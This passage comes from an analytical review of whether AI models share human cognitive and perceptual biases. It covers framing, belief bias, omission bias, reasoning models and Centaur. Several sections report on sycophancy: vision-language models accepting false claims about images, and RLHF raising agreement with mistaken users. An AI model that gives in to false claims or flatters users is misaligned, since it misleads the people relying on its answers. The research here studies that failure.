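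Adversarial training brings models part of the way towards human vision. In an earlier study by Golan and colleagues with digits and CIFAR-10 pictures, people tended to agree with an adversarially trained model when it and an ordinary model gave different answers. When two adversarially trained models gave different answers, the images often looked unrecognisable. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to avoid this.

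This experiment can't show whether the models inherited human failures, because the generated pictures had no correct label apart from people's own choices.

### Visual-cortex alignment and resistance to manipulation

In April 2026, Shah and colleagues reported a link between brain-like vision and resistance to a different kind of attack, in which a model is told false things about an image. They tested 12 vision-language models with 256 million to 10 billion parameters. To measure brain alignment, they tested how well each model's visual features predicted brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. To measure resistance, they showed each model photographs with false claims, such as that a clearly visible dog was not there. If the model disagreed, they pressed it further in a second message. They counted how often each model ended up accepting the claim, a failing known as sycophancy.

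Models that better predicted activity in the early visual areas tended to give in less, with a correlation of −0.441. Shah and colleagues suggest that accurate low-level vision anchors a model to what is in the picture. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The correlation would account for only about 19% of the variation between models, and it missed the usual significance threshold in a permutation test (p = 0.071), even though the test looked only for a negative correlation. For the visual cortex as a whole, the correlation was −0.255 and could easily be due to chance.

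The researchers also looked for correlations between six groups of brain areas and five kinds of false claim. Only one of the 30 correlations was significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two on average. That one was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

Shah and colleagues also point out that the main correlation stayed negative whichever model they left out, and put the probability of this happening by chance at less than 0.001. That figure treats the 12 results as independent, like coin tosses. But any two of them share ten models, so if the full correlation is moderately negative, these 12 will usually be negative too.

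Individual models fit the explanation poorly. Qwen2-VL-2B had the highest alignment with early visual areas but gave in 73.1% of the time. Two versions of SmolVLM had fairly similar alignment scores, 0.350 and 0.329, yet one gave in 3.7% of the time and the other 98.6%. This suggests that a model's language training affects how often it gives in far more than its resemblance to the visual cortex does.

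The test may not have measured resistance very well either. Three models accepted the first false claim in exactly 80.7% of cases, which would be very unlikely if each had based its answers on the pictures. Every claim was also false, so a model that always disagreed would have scored perfectly without using the picture. Including true claims would identify such a model.

Shah and colleagues propose training a model's visual system to match early visual cortex more closely and then repeating the test, which would show whether a closer match causes resistance. Testing people on the same claims would also help. People sometimes deny what they can plainly see when others insist on it, so a model that matched both human vision and human behaviour might give in more often.

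## Language models trained on human text and choices

Language models learn from what people write, without data about their brains. This makes them the largest test so far of copying human behaviour without copying the brain. Researchers have given them many of the problems that people get wrong.

### How training can pass on a bias

Developers first pretrain a language model on a large collection of text, adjusting it to assign a higher probability to each word that actually comes next. A perfect predictor of human text would predict people's mistakes too. For the original disease problem, it would match the students' choices and give the certain option a probability of 72% in the version about lives saved and 22% in the version about deaths. A program that always picked the more likely answer would choose the certain option every time in the version about lives saved and never in the version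 about deaths, which would double the gap between the versions from 50 percentage points to 100.

Developers then fine-tune the model, usually on instructions paired with good answers. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. Fine-tuning could remove a bias if the examples and raters consistently favour correct answers. It could also leave the bias unchanged, or strengthen it if the raters share it.

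*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how a model comes to agree with users who are wrong. It shows that RLHF increases this agreement if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than other answers, and reduces it if they earn a lower one. Even a mild preference among raters can have a large effect. Suppose that a model agrees with a mistaken user half the time, and that raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of such comparisons, the difference in reward is r = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A common form of RLHF multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(r/β), where a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. The model then agrees 60% of the time with β = 1, but 98% of the time with β = 0.1, because the odds rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

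Some biases come from a model's architecture rather than from people. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that in most language models, each word can draw only on the words before it. This can make a model sensitive to the order of the options, whatever text it learned from.

### Errors that people and models share

People judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. If all students are readers and some readers write essays, it doesn't follow that some students write essays, but people often accept this argument. They are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form which says that all students are readers and some readers are professors, so some students are professors.

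For *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) wrote new problems of this kind and gave them to people and to several language models, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. People and models were both more accurate when the logically correct answer was also the believable one. Their most common error was to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion was believable. The same individual problems also tended to be difficult for both.

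In a second task, people and models tended to make different errors. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, one should turn over the D and the 7, since a D behind the 7 would break it. People tend to choose the D and the 3, the two cards that the rule mentions. The models made this error less often than people, but more often chose cards like the F, which can't break the rule. Both did better with realistic rules. Lampinen and colleagues think the different errors may reflect different processes, although the models' errors also depended on how the researchers scored the answers.

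They suggest that the shared effect may arise because models copy faulty inferences from human writing, or because models learn independently that believable statements are more likely to come next, since most text is believable. The second explanation resembles the slow-speed prior in motion perception, a generally useful expectation that causes errors in unusual cases. Filtering faulty reasoning out of the training text wouldn't remove a bias that the model had learned from accurate sentences.

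More capable models have largely lost this bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments. On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when the two conflicted. The gap was 46.9 points in the worst case but below 2 points in the best models. These figures are rough because the researchers counted conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable.

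Intuitive errors had risen and fallen in the same way a few years earlier. In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) tested models on 150 puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and 50 questions with a false assumption, such as where whales have their gills. Small early models usually gave answers that were neither correct nor tempting. The largest versions of GPT-3 gave the tempting answer 84.5% of the time on average. ChatGPT answered 79.5% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered 97% correctly. The human error therefore appeared once models were capable enough to find the tempting answer, and faded as they became capable enough to reject it. Hagendorff and Fabi suspect that training in step-by-step reasoning explains the improvement, but OpenAI had not published the details.

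### Telling a tendency from a memorised answer

Famous puzzles appear many times online, often with discussions of the mistake people usually make. A model that makes the same mistake may have acquired a general tendency toward that kind of error, or it may just be repeating text from its training data, as some vision-language models do with famous illusions.

One way to test whether a model has memorised its answer to a puzzle is to write new problems with the same structure. Hagendorff and Fabi's assistants, who did not know the hypothesis, wrote new versions of each puzzle. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the processor costs $40 more than the cooker. GPT-3 answered that the cooker costs $160, but the right answer is $80. It can't have memorised $160 from the original puzzle, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together.

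Researchers can also remove the feature thought to cause the error. When Hagendorff and Fabi took out the misleading "more than" phrase, GPT-3 solved every puzzle of this type, so the error had depended on the same phrase that misleads people.

A third method is to edit a well-known problem and see whether the effect persists. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) did this with a framing problem and an AI decision model called Jev. In the original version, describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability that Jev assigned to the gamble by 34 percentage points, the same direction as in people. In the edited version, the loss description lowered that probability by 11 points. The human-like result therefore seems to have depended on the original scenario, though one edited version is not enough to show why.

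These methods can show that a tendency is general, but not that it came from people. To establish that, researchers would have to change the training text and see whether the tendency changed with it.

### Enlarged errors and errors people do not make

People often judge harm from an action more severely than equal harm from doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. The preprint *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports a first study that compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 moral dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

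A second study, with 490 people, replicated this result. Cheung and colleagues report that every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", a bias that people did not show, so rewording the question could change a model's advice about the same physical action. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* adds that the models kept both biases in more natural dilemmas, where people showed neither.

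*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song et al., 2026) tested newer models on 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend is able to put it down. In the first version the friend waits for the driver's instruction, and in the second the friend will go ahead unless the driver objects. Someone who answers "no" both times, neither giving the instruction nor objecting, leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second.

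| Model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |

Larger models in the same family answered "no" both times less often, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 4.3 more often made the opposite error of intervening both times. Inaction always meant answering "no" in Lee and colleagues' questions, so the double "no" answers they treat as omission bias could partly reflect the preference for "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. Lee and colleagues also selected dilemmas likely to divide opinion and did not test people on them, so we can't tell whether these rates are higher than human ones.

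Asking eight of the models to reason step by step cut the average rate at which they answered "no" both times from 30% to 14%, but raised the rate at which they answered "yes" both times from 6% to 14%. Asking them to argue against their first answer, a method psychologists developed to reduce bias in people, raised the rate of answering "no" both times to 40%.

Framing effects can also be larger in models than in people. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models four problems based on the disease problem, each worded once in terms of gains and once in terms of losses. The models answered without a reasoning step. When the wording changed from gains to losses, the share of answers choosing the certain option fell by 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 62 for GPT-4.1 and 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. In large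 studies of people, the gap on the disease problem is about 22 to 30 points. Memorisation may have contributed to the models' results, because all four problems kept the disease problem's numbers, with 600 people or other units at risk and a third of them saved by the certain option, and one also kept the story of a disease outbreak.

The researchers then let the models read up to four cards with more information about the options. GPT-4.1's gap fell to 4 points, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. GPT-4.1's improvement is hard to interpret because most of the cards counted against the gamble. The new facts might have led it to choose the certain option in both versions even if it was still sensitive to the wording.

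Wording may change how definite a model's advice is without reversing it. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compared how seven models answered high-stakes questions that stated the same probability as a gain or as a loss. The recommendation changed in 32% of 6,644 cases. In 92% of those changes, the model moved from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no" when the wording changed from gain to loss.

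### Separating pretraining from fine-tuning

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tests which stage of training produces a bias. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of examples. They trained each of the four combinations three times, with different random settings, and measured 32 biases in each resulting model. Models fine-tuned on the same examples should have similar biases if fine-tuning determines them, while models built from the same pretrained model should have similar biases if pretraining does.

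It mostly followed the original model. Grouping the models by pretraining gave a silhouette score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random groups. The score is near 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are completely separate, so pretraining mattered more, but even those groups overlapped a great deal. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

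Fine-tuning still strongly affected the size of some biases. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores mean a bias in the same direction as humans', the belief bias on invalid arguments rose from 0.00 to 0.53 in OLMo and from 0.03 to 0.39 in T5 after their developers fine-tuned them. On valid arguments, it rose from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5 but fell from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo. Itzhak and colleagues think that pretraining creates hidden tendencies that fine-tuning brings out. But the pretrained models may also have scored near zero because they had trouble following the questions.

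The opposite results on valid arguments are evidence against the idea that models simply inherit human biases from human text, since both models learned from such text but one showed the human bias and the other showed its reverse. Most versions kept the direction of their original model's bias after the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data. The two models also differ in size and design, so the experiment can't show whether the pretraining text caused the difference.

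### Reasoning models in 2026

Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, which might help them avoid errors that people make when they answer quickly. The evidence for this varies with the kind of question.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, nearly always chose the gamble with the higher average payoff. Neither the order of the options nor a change from gains to losses had much effect on them. Both strongly affected conversational models, which were much more sensitive than people to the gain or loss wording. Neither kind of model closely resembled people. The most similar leading model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of only 0.42 with human choices. Ge and colleagues compared related open models and traced the difference between the two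 kinds of model to training in mathematical reasoning. The experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, and a model could find the better average payoff in each by arithmetic.

Reasoning helped less with questions that have no such solution. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) used 30 management decisions to test six biases in models from four families. Reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models that answered directly, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. However, the amounts of reasoning were modest. GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, even when it could use thousands.

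Of the six biases, only anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself, went in the human direction. Four of the others went in the opposite direction in all seven models, but with five questions per bias, only the reversed framing effect was statistically reliable. A model with a reversed framing effect is still sensitive to wording. Telling the models to restate the numbers before answering reduced anchoring on all five questions, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

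A model can also make a human-like choice for different reasons than a person would. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models to choose between standard and premium products. All of them chose the premium product more often when the purchase was described as a treat or in similar terms. On average, they chose it more than twice as often as they did for a practical purchase. The researchers were testing a theory that people do this because they begin to care more about quality and less about price. They varied prices and quality in ten of the models' tests and found both changes in 26% of the combinations of model and description, close to the 25% expected if each change had gone up or down at random. They took the human pattern from earlier research and did not test people on the same questions.

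### Centaur

Centaur is the most deliberate attempt to copy human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, made the model by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. According to *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025), Centaur predicted people's choices better than every specialised model built for a single task.

A model can't predict people this well unless it reproduces their errors. This kind of training penalises a model by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the choice the person made. For the original disease problem, a model that gave the certain option probabilities of 72% and 22% under the two wordings would have an average penalty of 0.56. A model that ignored the wording could do no better than 0.69, by predicting 47% both times. Making Centaur consistent would therefore make it worse at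 predicting people. Engineers who wanted to turn such a model into a safe decision-maker would have to remove the errors that researchers need for predicting human behaviour. An accurate model of human choices could also help an attacker, since Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary was trained to steer people using a network that imitated them.

Critics accept that Centaur predicts well but doubt that it works the way people do. Pirolli calls it a step towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition", and notes that its creators softened their claims about a unified model of cognition before publication in 2025. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing behaviour is evidence of a shared mechanism, and argues that researchers must examine the training data closely before inferring one.

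*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur predicts people's choices accurately but behaves systematically differently from them when it acts as a participant itself. Suppose, for example, that people repeat their previous choice 90% of the time. A model that always predicts a repeat will be right 90% of the time if it sees each person's real previous choice. But if it made its own choices, it would never switch, even if its first option stopped giving rewards. A model trained to imitate people can therefore lack their ability to adapt, one of the strengths engineers most want to copy.

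### Selecting strengths from behaviour

Developers already practise a kind of selective emulation when they train models on good answers instead of typical ones. This works best when they can check the answers. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) reports that larger models answer questions about beliefs more rationally but give more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Developers can check a belief, such as a forecast, against events, but they have no similar standard for a preference, such as how much risk to accept.

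When developers can check the answers, it is possible to remove human errors without making a model less capable. GPT-4 avoided most of the intuitive errors and solved more of the same puzzles, whereas γ-Net became worse at finding contours when Linsley and colleagues corrected its tilt illusion. Otherwise, developers have to recognise a biased judgement without knowing the right answer. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes estimating how likely each human comparison is to be biased and giving suspect ones less weight. Models trained this way more often preferred the unbiased answer in a pair, but the method can only filter out biases that someone knows how to detect.

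These successes don't show that engineers could remove the same errors from a copy of the brain's computations. The card task and the product choices suggest that models can produce human-like results through a different process, so an error that is easy to train out of a language model might be part of a useful mechanism in a brain. We also can't assume that the copy would share the models' failures. If RLHF exaggerates a bias in a chatbot, a copy that never learned from raters' preferences might not have that problem.
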